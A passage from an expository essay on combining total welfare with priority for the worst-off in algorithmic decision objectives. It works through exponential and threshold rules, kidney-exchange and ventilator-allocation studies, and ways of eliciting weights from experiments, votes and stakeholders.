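Setting η = 1 ranks outcomes by the product of everyone's welfare, a rule engineers use to share out bandwidth and time traffic signals. One argument for it is that John Nash derived it as the solution to bargaining between two people. But Chen and Hooker point out that his proof assumes the ranking stays the same when each person's utility is rescaled separately. That assumption arguably rules out the comparisons between people that any judgement of fairness needs. The solution also depends on what each side would have if talks failed, so an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair bargain.

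If η is 1 or more, the score falls without limit as anyone's welfare approaches zero, so any outcome with someone at zero ranks below every outcome with no one at zero. The family gives no usable score for welfare below zero unless the designer moves the zero point, which changes the ranking.

### Equal additions and equal percentages

The power family responds to ratios, so doubling everyone's level in every option leaves the ranking unchanged. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm thought this misses something, and Echenique and colleagues quote his example of the French general strike of May 1968, which ended with a 13% rise in all payrolls. Labourers on 80 pounds a month got 10 pounds more, while executives on 800 pounds got 100 pounds more. Inequality did not change on an index based on ratios, but the radicals who had started the protests felt cheated.

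The exponential family, g(w) = −e^(−λw), responds to differences instead. Adding 10 to everyone's level multiplies every option's score by the same positive number, so the ranking can't change. In the running example, B wins at λ = 0.05, C wins at 0.1 and 0.2, and A wins at 0.3, whether or not all three people gain 10 in every option. Under the power family, the gain can change the ranking. At η = 3, A wins among the original options, but C wins after everyone gains 10.

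The exponential family has the opposite sensitivity. At λ = 0.2 it ranks C first, but if every level doubles it ranks A first. It also lacks the feature that made the power curve attractive, because its exchange rate depends only on the gap between two people's levels. At λ = 0.1, a unit for the person behind is worth about 6 units for someone 18 units ahead, whether they are at 2 and 20 or at 1,002 and 1,020. But it can handle levels at or below zero, so the choice between the families depends partly on whether the welfare scale has a meaningful zero.

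Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, applies the exponential family to machine learning. A predictive model makes an error, or loss, for each person, and Rigobon treats that loss as the harm the model does to the person. The objective to minimise is

(1/λ) · log(average of e^(λ·loss))

When λ is close to zero, this is nearly the average loss, and as λ grows it approaches the largest loss. Suppose one model gives four people losses of (1, 1, 1, 5) and another gives all of them 3. At λ = 0.5 the first model scores about 2.9 and the second 3, so the first is better. At λ = 1 the first scores about 3.7 and the second still scores 3, so the second is better.

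The objective is smooth, which makes it easier to optimise than the maximum loss. Rigobon found in several real datasets that more complex models could lower both the average and the worst loss, so part of the apparent conflict came from models that were too simple. But a large λ gives outliers more influence. A data scientist may discard a very badly predicted case as noise, whereas a designer who cares about the worst-off person has to treat it as the most important case. If that case is a recording error, fitting it will distort the whole model.

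### Maximin until the gap is too large

Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, start from a common reaction to maximin in health care, which is that the worst-off patient should come first unless this takes too much from everyone else. Some patients are so hard to treat that bringing them level with the others would require great sacrifices. For two people, their function follows maximin while the gap is at most Δ (delta) and total welfare once the gap is larger:

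2·min + Δ, if the gap is at most Δ

w₁ + w₂, if the gap is more than Δ

The added Δ prevents the score from jumping when the gap passes Δ. Two people's total equals twice the lower level plus the gap, so the two lines give the same number when the gap is exactly Δ. Suppose Δ is 15 and Nagel's children could be at (20, 10), as in the city, or at (21, 5). Without the added Δ, the first pair would score 20, because its gap is within the limit, and the second would score 26, because its gap isn't. The objective would then reward the family for making the second child worse off. With the added Δ, the scores are 35 and 26.

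We can also write the whole function as 2·min + max(gap, Δ). In Nagel's case this gives the city 20 + max(10, Δ) and the suburb 18 + max(16, Δ). The two tie at 34 when Δ is 14. The family moves to the suburb if Δ is smaller and to the city if it is larger.

Hooker and Williams considered T + b·min but preferred their own function because they didn't see how anyone could justify a particular b. Their Δ has the same units as welfare. If welfare is measured in quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by their quality), Δ is the number of these years by which one patient can be ahead of another before the function puts efficiency first. Society has to agree on Δ only once and can then apply the same policy to every budget.

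Having natural units is an advantage, though b can also be read as an exchange rate. But the effect of Δ is less attractive than its description suggests. With Δ = 14, two people at (10, 10) score 34. Any outcome with a gap above 14 and a total above 34 beats this, however low the worse-off person falls, so (0, 35) wins. The worst-off person therefore loses all special protection when inequality is greatest. Similarly, moving 2 units from a person at 30 to a person at 5 leaves the score at 35, because the gap is still above 14. Hooker and Williams have in mind cases where a large gap shows that helping takes a lot of resources, but the function treats a large gap the same way when narrowing it takes few.

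For N people the function becomes

(N − 1)·Δ + N·min + the sum of max(0, wᵢ − min − Δ)

Everyone within Δ of the worst-off person counts as if they were at that person's level, and everyone else counts at their actual level minus Δ. Hooker and Williams showed that standard optimisation software can maximise the total of these values, and in their health-care tests it took a few seconds even with a thousand groups or more. In the three-person example, B wins when Δ is below 6, A wins when it is above 6, and C never wins.

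Chen and Hooker found a more serious fault, which is that among the people near the bottom, only the lowest level affects the score. With Δ = 10, the outcomes (5, 5, 5) and (5, 14, 14) both score 35, even though two people have 9 fewer units each in the first. Chen and Hooker therefore replace maximin with leximin, maximising a series of functions in turn so that the second-lowest level and those above it also count. Solving a health-care problem and a problem of placing emergency shelters this way took between a fraction of a second and 18 seconds for each value of Δ.

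### One principle strictly first

A designer may think that no gain in total welfare justifies lower welfare for the worst-off person. The objective then ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person and uses total welfare only to break ties.

Using total welfare to break leximin's ties has no effect, because leximin ties two outcomes only when they contain the same levels, and then their totals are the same too. Total welfare can affect the ranking only if the first stage is coarser, as maximin is. "Maximin first, then the total" ranks (5, 14, 14) above (5, 5, 5), as Strong Pareto requires, and ranks (5, 9, 20) above (5, 14, 14) because its total is 34 instead of 33.

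Giving the worst-off strict precedence causes trouble when they are almost equally well off in two outcomes. The rule prefers (10, 10, 10) to (9.99, 1,000, 1,000), and would still do so if each 1,000 were a million. No gain in total welfare can make up for a loss of a hundredth of a unit at the lowest level, because the rule compares totals only when the lowest levels are tied. Reversing the order doesn't help. If total welfare comes first and the lowest level breaks ties, the worst-off person matters only when two totals are exactly equal, which hardly ever happens when welfare is measured finely. Either order technically meets the requirement that each principle have influence, but the second principle has very little in practice.

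Strict precedence is the limit of a weighted sum with a huge weight. If a system records the welfare of three people between 0 and 100 to two decimal places, then T + b·min with b = 30,000 gives the same ranking as maximin followed by the total, because the smallest recordable gain at the bottom adds 300 and no difference in totals exceeds that. (Imitating full leximin this way takes a separate weight for each place in the order. Chen and Hooker warn that these weights differ so much in size that they make the calculations numerically unstable.)

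Sufficientism gives precedence to people below a level of welfare that counts as enough, rather than to a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version with two scores. The primary score is the sum of everyone's welfare after each person's level is capped at the threshold and passed through a prioritarian curve. The secondary score is the sum of everyone's welfare after levels below the threshold are raised to it. The secondary score matters only if the primary scores are equal.

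In the running example this rule can choose any of the three serious options:

| Threshold | A, capped | B, capped | C, capped | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2) | B, on the secondary score |
| 7 | (7, 7, 7) | (2, 7, 7) | (7, 7, 7) | C, on the secondary score |
| 10 | (10, 10, 10) | (2, 10, 10) | (7, 10, 10) | A |

Sufficientism is attractive because some needs seem different in kind from anything beyond them, so no number of luxuries for people who already have enough should outweigh one person's hunger. Unlike maximin, it also stops giving priority to the worst-off person once that person has enough.

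But it has the same trouble with tiny gains. At a threshold of 7, C beats A, but if the worst-off person in C falls from 7 to 6.999 and nothing else changes, A wins. A gain of a thousandth of a unit that lifts one person to the threshold outweighs any loss to people above it, as long as they remain at or above it. A system whose welfare estimates are off by even a tenth of a unit will often be unable to tell whether someone has reached the threshold, and therefore which outcome ranks higher.

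Sufficientism is utilitarian above the threshold, so it is indifferent to transfers between two people above it, which violates Pigou–Dalton. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes prioritarianism with a lexical threshold, which uses a prioritarian curve both above and below the threshold. This version satisfies Pigou–Dalton and separability, but it still violates continuity.

### A rule for kidney exchange

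*Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (McElfresh and Dickerson, 2017) was an early attempt to combine strict precedence with a gap threshold in a practical setting. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, either in cycles or in chains that begin with a donor who isn't paired with a patient. Exchanges at that time usually maximised the weighted number of transplants. This put highly sensitised patients at a disadvantage, because their blood reacts against most donor organs and they are hard to match.

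Two existing rules were meant to help these patients. A lexicographic rule required a matching to give them at least a fixed fraction of the most they could get. A weighted rule multiplied the value of each of their transplants by 1 + γ. McElfresh and Dickerson judged both by the price of fairness, which is the share of total benefit lost by choosing the fair matching over the most efficient one. They proved that in the worst case this share can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

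Suppose an unpaired donor can either give a kidney to one highly sensitised patient, where the chain ends, or start a chain of 20 transplants for other patients. Under the lexicographic rule, the sensitised patient gets the kidney, so one transplant takes place instead of 20. The weighted rule makes the same choice if γ is above 19.

Their own rule applies the idea of Hooker and Williams to two groups. Let H be the total benefit to highly sensitised patients and L the total benefit to the others. The score is

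2·H, if the gap between H and L is at most Δ

H + L − Δ, if L is ahead by more than Δ

H + L + Δ, if H is ahead by more than Δ

If the best matching lies within the limit, the rule breaks ties by choosing the matching with the larger L. Hooker and Williams give priority to whichever group turns out to be worse off, but here the policymaker names the priority group in advance.

The score never differs from the total H + L by more than Δ. (Within the limit, 2·H equals the total plus H − L.) The chosen matching can therefore fall short of the most efficient one by at most 2Δ. If Δ is 10% of the largest possible total, the price of fairness, meaning the share of that total lost, can't exceed 20%. Hooker and Williams's Δ limits a gap between people, whereas here it also lets policymakers cap the total lost to fairness.

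A rule with such a ceiling may do nothing for the priority group, though. Suppose the efficient matching gives 2 transplants to sensitised patients and 30 to others, while another matching gives them 8 and 18. The second gives up 6 of the 32 transplants, or about 19%. A rule with a 20% ceiling (Δ = 3.2) still rejects it, because the efficient matching scores 28.8 and the other 22.8. The second matching wins only if Δ is above 16, where the guaranteed ceiling has risen to 100% and no longer limits the loss. The rule also compares group totals, so a small group can be far enough behind to put the rule in its utilitarian range even if its members do as well as everybody else.

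McElfresh and Dickerson tested the rules on 314 matching problems from the United Network for Organ Sharing's US exchange between 2010 and 2016. They also varied the chance that a planned transplant would go ahead. This matters because a chain fails if one of its transplants fails, and fair matchings often need longer chains to reach sensitised patients.

With Δ at 10% of the efficient total, the new rule kept the efficiency loss within 20% in every case. But when planned transplants were unlikely to go ahead, it gave highly sensitised patients no benefit in the worst cases. The lexicographic rule always gave these patients at least the required tenth of their maximum, but its worst-case loss grew steadily as transplants became less reliable. The weighted rule guaranteed neither a minimum benefit for these patients nor a limit on the loss. McElfresh and Dickerson concluded that policymakers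 could choose between guaranteeing the disadvantaged group a minimum and capping the loss of efficiency.

These losses were much larger than earlier theory had suggested. In a standard mathematical model with densely connected patients and donors, the price of fairness is at most 2/33, or about 6%, and it falls to zero if there is more than one unpaired donor for every eight patient–donor pairs. Real exchanges were sparser. The loss from a fair rule therefore depends heavily on the options available, and a designer can't determine it from the formula alone.

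### Weights that depend on how well everyone is doing

Hospitals normally give a good deal of priority to the sickest patients. When an emergency overwhelms them, many guidelines call for saving as many lives as possible instead. New York State's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators in an influenza pandemic did this explicitly. Echenique and colleagues ask whether a single objective can include such a switch, so that the priority given to the worst-off depends on the overall level of welfare.

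The obvious way to combine the criteria is to use total or average welfare below a threshold and maximin above it. The paper's ventilator example shows a problem with this rule. Two patients need the only ventilator, which doubles a patient's chance of survival. Without it, the weaker patient has a 10% chance and the stronger patient 50%. (These figures come from a later illustration in the same paper.) Treating the stronger patient gives the weaker and stronger patients chances of (0.1, 1), with an average of 0.55. Treating the weaker patient gives (0.2, 0.5), with a minimum of 0.2. Suppose that a crisis is any situation in which social welfare is below 0.4.

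If the hospital assumes a crisis, it uses the average and treats the stronger patient. Social welfare is then 0.55, so there is no crisis. If it assumes normal times, it uses the minimum and treats the weaker patient. Social welfare is then 0.2, so there is a crisis. Whichever rule it uses, the result implies it should have used the other.

The contradiction arises because the line makes the priority of the worst-off jump. Echenique and colleagues let it rise gradually and require that the level of welfare used to set the priority be the same as the level that comes out. In their simplest version, the welfare v of an outcome has to satisfy

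v = (1 − v)·average + v·min

This is the mixture of average and minimum that Bossert and Kamaga defended, except that the weight on the minimum is v itself. The left side rises with v, while the right side falls or stays the same, because the average is never below the minimum. So exactly one value works:

v = average / (1 + average − min)

Treating the stronger patient gives a welfare of 0.55/1.45, or about 0.38, and treating the weaker patient gives 0.35/1.15, or about 0.30, so the stronger patient gets the ventilator. No contradiction remains, because 0.38 is both the welfare of this outcome and the weight on the minimum used to calculate it.

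With many patients, the choice depends on supply. Echenique and colleagues keep the same survival chances and let the hospital treat either strong patients first or weak patients first. They prove that no other policy does better than both. Suppose that 15% of patients are weak. If there are ventilators for half of all patients, treating the weak first gives welfare of about 0.441, against 0.434 for treating the strong first. The policies tie at 0.375 when there are ventilators for 20% of patients, and below that the rule is to treat the strong first. More generally, if there are ventilators for between about 14% and 78% of patients, the rule switches from one policy to the other when the share of weak patients equals (1 + k)/8, with k the number of ventilators per patient.

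At a supply of 20% the hospital could still treat every weak patient, so this change comes from the shift in weights. Below 15% it couldn't, and some weak patient would be left at 10% under either policy. The minimum is then the same, so the policy with the higher average wins whatever the survival chances or the weights.

That last point weakens the case for variable weights. An ordinary mixture with a fixed weight of 0.4 on the minimum also treats the weak first when ventilators are plentiful and the strong first when they are scarce, but it switches at 15% instead of 20%. So a good part of what looks like a change of values in a crisis can come from applying the same objective to worse options.

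A hospital could also avoid the contradiction by defining a crisis beforehand, for instance by the number of ventilators per patient, which doesn't depend on who gets them. Echenique and colleagues accept this, but say the designer would have to justify both the list of situations and the rule assigned to each. They derive the changing weights from conditions on the ranking. The main condition, increasing inequality aversion, requires that if an unequal outcome is better than an equal one, it remains better when everyone's welfare in both shrinks in the same proportion. The exponential family also meets this condition, which is why doubling every level made it switch from C to A, and it needs no circular definition.

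Other evidence points the opposite way. Echenique and colleagues note that during the Asian financial crisis that began in 1997, Indonesia directed scholarships to the poorest students and grants to schools in the poorest districts. They also cite a 2025 study by Costa-Font and Cowell, which found that people's aversion to inequality falls as their income rises. Someone might prefer that two people earn $50,000 each rather than $95,000 and $25,000, but prefer $190,000 and $50,000 to $100,000 each. No power curve allows both preferences, because the second pair of options is the first with every income doubled.

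To accommodate them, Echenique and colleagues also describe functions in which priority to the worst-off grows as welfare falls. In the most extreme version, only the minimum counts until the worst-off person reaches a threshold, and only the average counts after that. With the threshold at 5, the function ranks C highest in the running example, because B leaves someone at 2 and C has a higher average than A. But like sufficientism, this version is very sensitive to small differences around the threshold. An outcome of (5.01, 20, 20) scores about 15, while (4.99, 20, 20) scores 4.99.

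The ventilator and income cases may conflict less than they seem to. A ventilator adds 50 percentage points to a strong patient's chance of survival and only 10 to a weak patient's, so helping the worst-off means giving up a lot of total welfare. Money usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so in that case helping the worst-off sacrifices little or no total welfare. Part of the disagreement over whether hard times call for more priority or less is therefore about how much total welfare is lost by helping the worst-off, and an objective with fixed weights already accounts for this if its welfare numbers are right.

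## Choosing the weights

Every form so far contains at least one number that somebody has to choose, such as b, η or Δ. Under T + b·min, a unit of welfare for the worst-off person adds 1 + b to the score, while a unit for anyone else adds 1. At b = 1.5, an AI maximizing this score would therefore take up to 2.5 units from a better-off person to give the worst-off person one.

A unit of welfare given to the worst-off person counts as 1 + b only when that person is alone at the bottom. If two people share the lowest level, helping only one of them leaves the minimum unchanged, so the unit counts as 1. Helping both by one unit adds 2 + b, so each unit counts as 1 + b/2. If a thousand people are tied at the bottom and all are helped by one unit, each unit counts as 1 + b/1,000. A system that records welfare on a coarse scale, say from 1 to 10, will have many such ties.

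### How the price changes with the number of people

For a fixed group, the average and the total give the same ranking, so a utilitarian can use either. Once the objective also includes the minimum, the same weight produces a different trade-off depending on whether the average or the total is used.

Under the objective 0.9 × average + 0.1 × min, the worst-off person's relative weight grows with the population. In a group of three, the objective is equivalent to b = 1/3. In a population of a million, a unit for an ordinary person raises the average by a millionth and adds 0.0000009 to the score. A unit for the worst-off person adds that amount plus 0.1, so it counts about 111,000 times as much. The score would rise even if every other person lost 0.11 units to raise the worst-off person by one unit.

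Using the total with a fixed b has the opposite effect. A unit of welfare for the worst-off person still counts 1 + b times as much as a unit for anyone else, but as the population grows, the minimum has less influence over policies that affect everybody. At b = 9, a loss of one unit for the worst-off person lowers the score by 10. In a group of ten, the other nine would each have to gain more than 1.1 units to outweigh this loss. In a population of a million, a gain of 0.00002 units each is enough.

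Both versions are defensible. The average suits a designer who cares about the lowest level a society allows and thinks the society's size makes no difference to that, while the total suits one who is comparing one person's claim with another's. A weight that looks reasonable in a small example may be unreasonable for a large population.

One way to avoid both extremes is to give the extra weight to a fixed share of people, such as the worst-off tenth. Each of them then has a weight of 1 + b whatever the size of the population, and ties at the bottom matter less. But a person far worse off than the rest of that tenth gets no more priority than the others in it.

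The inequality weight c needs a similar adjustment, because each person belongs to more pairs as the group grows. Strong Pareto caps c at 1/(N − 1), which is about one millionth for a million people. Setting c = k/N, with k between 0 and 1, keeps the trade-off between equality and total welfare roughly steady as N grows. At k = 0.5 and b = 0, a unit of welfare in any large group counts as about 1.5 if it goes to the worst-off person and 0.5 if it goes to the best-off.

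### How much may a transfer lose?

A designer can choose b by asking how much of a transfer can be lost before it stops being worth making. Suppose the worst-off person is at 5 and someone else is at 20. We can take one unit from the person at 20, but part of it is lost before it reaches the person at 5.

Someone who would accept a loss of up to 60% values 0.4 units at the bottom as much as one unit at 20. So 0.4 × (1 + b) = 1, and b = 1.5. In general, b = L/(1 − L), where L is the largest acceptable loss, so losses of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to b = 1, 3 and 9.

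The same answer gives a value for η, the inequality aversion of a power curve. With that curve, a unit at 5 is worth (20/5)^η units at 20, so 4^η = 2.5 and η is about 0.66. In the running example of A (10, 10, 10), B (2, 20, 20) and C (7, 12, 17), C ranks highest with either b = 1.5 or η = 0.66.

The two forms disagree about other donors, so more questions of the same kind can help a designer choose between them. For a small transfer to the person at 5, the largest acceptable losses are:

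| Donor's level | b = 1.5 | η = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 37% |
| 20 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 60% | 86% |

Someone who would tolerate more waste when the donor is richer is closer to the curve.

An objective with an inequality term has two weights, so finding them takes at least two questions. With three people and weights of b = 1 and c = 0.1, a transfer to the worst-off person may lose up to 55% if it comes from the middle person and up to 64% if it comes from the best-off. A designer who asked only about transfers from the best-off person, and left c out of the formula, would conclude that b is 1.75 instead of 1.

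These questions have to be about welfare, but people may answer as if they were about money. *The Equality Objection*, part of an online textbook on utilitarianism, takes a choice between equality and a larger total of welfare and restates it in dollars, allowing for extra money doing less for people who already have more. Either 1,000 people get $13,500 each, or 500 get $10,000 each and 500 get $50,000 each. The textbook argues that when the choice is put this way, it is no longer obvious that utilitarians are wrong to prefer the unequal outcome.

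The same correction applies to leaks. Suppose someone would let 80% of a dollar leak away in a transfer from a person on $50,000 to a person on $10,000. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a dollar does five times as much for the poorer person, so even a utilitarian with b = 0 would accept that loss. A designer who treated the 80% as a loss of welfare rather than money would set b at 4.

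### What people choose in experiments

Economists also infer these trade-offs from how people divide payoffs. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) lists several influential models of such choices, including the social-welfare model of Charness and Rabin (2002) and the maximin-efficiency model of Engelmann and Strobel (2004). In both, a person can value the total as well as the lowest payoff, as in T + b·min.

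In their own experiment, Stanley and colleagues asked participants to choose between two allocations, each of which gave the chooser and another person a payoff from 1 to 5. They compared 526 possible formulas for these choices and found that most people put positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much on their own. People also disliked being ahead more than being behind, which reverses the usual finding.

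Because of that nine-to-one ratio, choices by people with a stake in the result will mostly reflect self-interest, which makes it hard to learn b from them. When people divide a fixed sum, giving more to the other person usually also narrows the gap between them, so the experimenter can't tell generosity from dislike of inequality. Even when the sum varies, choices about two people can't separate b from c, so estimating both requires options that affect at least three people.

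Experiments with Rawls's veil of ignorance try to keep self-interest out. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which adapts a well-known experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer for AI agents, describes the original design. Students in 34 groups of five considered four principles for distributing income:

- the highest income for the worst-off
- the highest average
- the highest average with a guaranteed minimum
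- the highest average with a cap on inequality

Frohlich and colleagues found support for hybrid principles that combine an income floor with maximisation. Their participants chose a principle without knowing which of five income classes they would land in, and received a dollar for every $10,000 of income.

We can use a preference for a floor to narrow b to a range, but that range depends on the options available. In the running example, a floor of 5 leads to C, as does any b between 1.2 and 2.

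Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the veil to AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. Across five studies, 2,508 online participants did a tree-harvesting task with three other players, whom most of them believed were people. Some fields had more trees than others, and an AI assistant could help with the harvest. Participants told the assistant either to help the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible. Some made this choice knowing which field they had, and others made it behind the veil, without knowing.

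In the first four studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose to help the disadvantaged. Their odds of doing so were 9.3 times as high in the first study, and 2.6 and 2.2 times as high in the two largest. Odds 2.6 times as high would raise a group's share from 40% to about 63%. In the second study, they were also more likely to keep to that choice when participants later chose again from a new position. Among those who had first chosen to help the disadvantaged and would now lose out by doing so, 66% of the veil group repeated their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position.

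It is less clear why they chose this way. People behind a veil may favour the worst-off because they fear being the worst-off themselves. Weidinger and colleagues found that references to fairness in people's explanations predicted their choices much better than attitudes to risk did. But people who have just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally call the choice fair, whatever their motive. In the fourth study, the veil had an effect even though participants knew the other players were bots, which could hardly benefit from fairness. An earlier experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues cite, provides better evidence of real concern for others. People behind the veil gave the worst-off more priority when the decision affected others than when it affected only themselves, and fear of risk alone can't explain that difference.

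Wording matters as well. When the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the verbal descriptions in the fifth study, the veil had no significant effect. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, a 2024 paper, reports that in several other experiments people decided differently before and after learning their roles, while the effects in others were mixed or absent. Where there is a difference, people tend to be more generous before they learn their roles.

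None of this gives a value of b, because a choice between two principles can only put a limit on it. If each tree adds the same welfare, someone who would have an assistant add 10 trees to the poorest field rather than 15 to the richest must have a b of at least 0.5. An experimenter has to vary the amounts to narrow b down.

### Letting people vote on the result

A designer could avoid naming weights by training a system to win votes. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. Four players each received coins in every round and decided how many to put into a common fund. One player always got 10 coins, and the others got between 2 and 10. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then shared it out. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win these virtual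 players' votes.

New human players tried the learned rule and a rival rule, then voted between them. The learned rule got 66.2% of the votes against equal shares and 60.8% against paying people in proportion to what they put in. Its closest rival paid people according to the fraction of their own coins they had contributed. Against this rival, the learned rule got 54.5% of the votes overall and 47.4% when starting positions were most unequal, though the latter was not reliably different from an even split.

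*Deep mechanism design*, a later review, explains why the simpler rules work poorly. When players start with unequal amounts, paying in proportion to contributions widens the gap, while equal shares discourage the richest player from contributing. The redistribution rule therefore partly determines which distributions are possible.

The learned rule broadly followed the closest rival, but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. No choice of b and c can reproduce this, because T + b·min − c·I depends only on how well off people end up, while the learned rule also depends on how much they contributed. If people think free riders deserve less, a designer who fits b to their votes will get a misleading value.

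Koster and colleagues also found that a player's own payout, relative to their starting coins, best predicted their vote, and they built the virtual voters accordingly. In their game, the poorer players outnumbered the rich one, so a majority had reason to support redistribution. They acknowledge that the method could otherwise favour a majority over a minority. If the three people in the running example vote for whichever option gives them more, B beats both A and C by two votes to one, leaving the first person at 2.

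### Weights from stakeholders

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people directly about the trade-offs by having them compare the overall results of two allocation systems. Earlier work on organ allocation often asked which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends.

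Their method keeps track of every set of weights that is consistent with a person's answers so far. It then asks about two options that a set of weights near the middle of this range would score equally, so either answer rules out a large part of the range. The same idea works for b. A and B tie at b = 1.5, and A and C tie at b = 2. Someone who prefers A to B and C to A must therefore have a b between 1.5 and 2. (With six weights the procedure is more complicated, and a further stage guarantees that it reaches a chosen accuracy.)

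The 26 respondents, from academic communities, answered about 40 questions each. Their weights add up to 1, apart from rounding:

| Result of the system | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant rate within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
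| Transplant rate, patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

To test the weights, the researchers asked each person ten more questions. The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers exactly, or 80% when questions the person had found too close to call were excluded. Language models that also read people's written explanations did no better than the weights, although only 13 people had supplied explanations. These results give some support to a weighted sum. A weighted sum also has a practical advantage, because the number of questions needed to learn an arbitrary preference well enough to optimise it can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

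Each weight is the value of moving a result from one end of its 0-to-1 scale to the other, not the value of a single life year or transplant. If the life-years scale covered twice as many years and its weight stayed at 0.37, each year would count half as much.

In a simulation with data from 2019, a policy trained on the average weights achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. The elicited weights define this score, so a high score can't show that the weights are right. The gap between the two policies also overstates how much the equity weights matter, because a simple policy that always chose the patient with the most predicted life years to gain achieved 92%. Compared with that simple policy, the trained one raised the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities from 60.8% to 66.2%, but gained about a tenth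 of a life year less per donor.

Averaging the respondents' weights is itself an ethical choice. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to maximising the sum of the respondents' utilities, so a utilitarian rule determines how much equity counts. Averaging treats each respondent's view as equally important and lets strong support from a few people make up for indifference among the rest. This may have happened with biologically disadvantaged patients, where the standard deviation of the weights is larger than the mean.

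Averaging also requires a common scale for different people's weights, and the scale can change the result. Suppose one stakeholder has b = 0 and another has b = 9. Averaging them gives b = 4.5, and A scores highest. If we first rescale each person's weights on the total and the minimum to add up to 1, they become (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.55, 0.45), which corresponds to b = 0.82, and B scores highest.

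When there is one weight to set and an odd number of stakeholders, using the median avoids this problem. If a third stakeholder has b = 1.5, that value is the median on either scale, and the objective selects C. The ranking of any two outcomes reverses at no more than one value of b, so the median stakeholder always agrees with the majority. This guarantee does not extend to setting several weights at once.

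### Values and credences

The weight on the minimum may reflect how much the designer thinks the worst-off person's welfare matters relative to total welfare. Or the designer may be unsure whether maximin or total utilitarianism is correct, which philosophers call moral uncertainty, and use the weight to reflect how likely they think maximin is to be right. A designer who is 50% confident in each view might give each a weight of one half and maximise the expected score.

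But credences don't put the two theories on a common scale. If we represent utilitarianism by total welfare, equal credences give b = 1, and the objective chooses B. If we represent it by average welfare, then for a group of three, equal credences give b = 3, and the objective chooses A. For a fixed group, a utilitarian has no reason to prefer one measure to the other, but the choice between them reverses the decision. The designer therefore needs an exchange rate between the theories as well as credences.

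Some people would avoid the comparison by following whichever theory they think is most likely to be right. A designer who is 51% confident in utilitarianism would then give no extra priority to the worst-off person, which seems too important a decision to depend on one percentage point.

How a weight should change also depends on what it stands for. A good argument against maximin should lower a weight that expresses credence in it, but may give no reason to change a weight that expresses how much the worst-off matter. An average of stakeholders' weights can change when other people join the panel, even if nobody has changed their mind. A designer should therefore record what a weight stands for. Otherwise someone may later reduce it for moral uncertainty that was already factored in.

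### Ranking without an agreed weight

If people cannot agree on a weight, the system can still use the rankings that the principles share. Kamaga studied this intersection approach for total utilitarianism and leximin. One outcome ranks above another only if both rules support that ranking, and otherwise the pair remains unranked. Unlike a majority vote among principles, this approach cannot produce circular rankings.

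This approach settles little in the running example. A and C both rank above D (5, 5, 5) because they have higher totals and higher minimums. B has a higher total than D but a lower minimum, so the approach does not rank B against D, nor does it rank A, B and C against each other. It rules out outcomes that do badly by both standards, but it does not decide the cases where total welfare conflicts with the welfare of the worst-off person, which are why the designer wanted a weight.

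Separability again prevents a gradual compromise that would fill the gaps. Kamaga shows that the only complete rankings that satisfy separability, full comparability of welfare and his equity conditions are leximin and total welfare with ties broken by leximin.

If stakeholders can't agree on a value for b, agreeing on a range is more useful than giving up on a number altogether. Suppose they all accept that b lies between 1.5 and 2. C scores at least as high as A and B throughout that range, so the system can choose C without an exact value for b. Each score is linear in b, so checking the two ends of the range is enough to confirm this.

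When some options remain unranked, the system needs another way to choose. It could refer the decision to a person, or keep things as they are, which favours whoever benefits from the current arrangement. Treating unranked options as interchangeable is riskier. The system could move from A to B because the two rules rank them differently, and later from B to D for the same reason. It would then have moved from 10 each in A to 5 each in D, which is worse under both rules. To prevent this, the system can record the options it has passed up and reject any option that ranks below one of them.

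## What a combined objective permits and forbids for a fixed group of people

Weights that look sensible in the abstract can produce unwanted verdicts, so a designer should try an objective on small cases before a system uses it. The cases below test total utilitarianism, prioritarianism, maximin and T + b·min − c·I. The prioritarian rule is a sum of logarithms unless stated otherwise. Every outcome contains the same people, and no case involves chance.

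### Making the best-off person worse off

Suppose three people are at (5, 5, 9) and a system could bring the third down to 5, which would help nobody. This is a loss of 4 under total utilitarianism. It is also a loss under any prioritarian curve, because the curve always rises. Maximin ranks the two outcomes equally because the lowest level is 5 in both, so a system that follows maximin alone might choose either. Under T + b·min − c·I, the total falls by 4 and inequality falls from 8 to 0. The score changes by 8c − 4, so the change raises the score if c exceeds 0.5.

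The weight b makes no difference here, because harming someone above the bottom leaves the minimum where it was. For a group of N people, if the best-off person loses d units and is still at the top, the total falls by d and inequality falls by (N − 1)·d. The score changes by

d · [c·(N − 1) − 1]

which is positive when c is above 1/(N − 1), the limit that the rank weights gave earlier. Everyone else has a larger rank weight, so keeping c below that limit rules out levelling down altogether.

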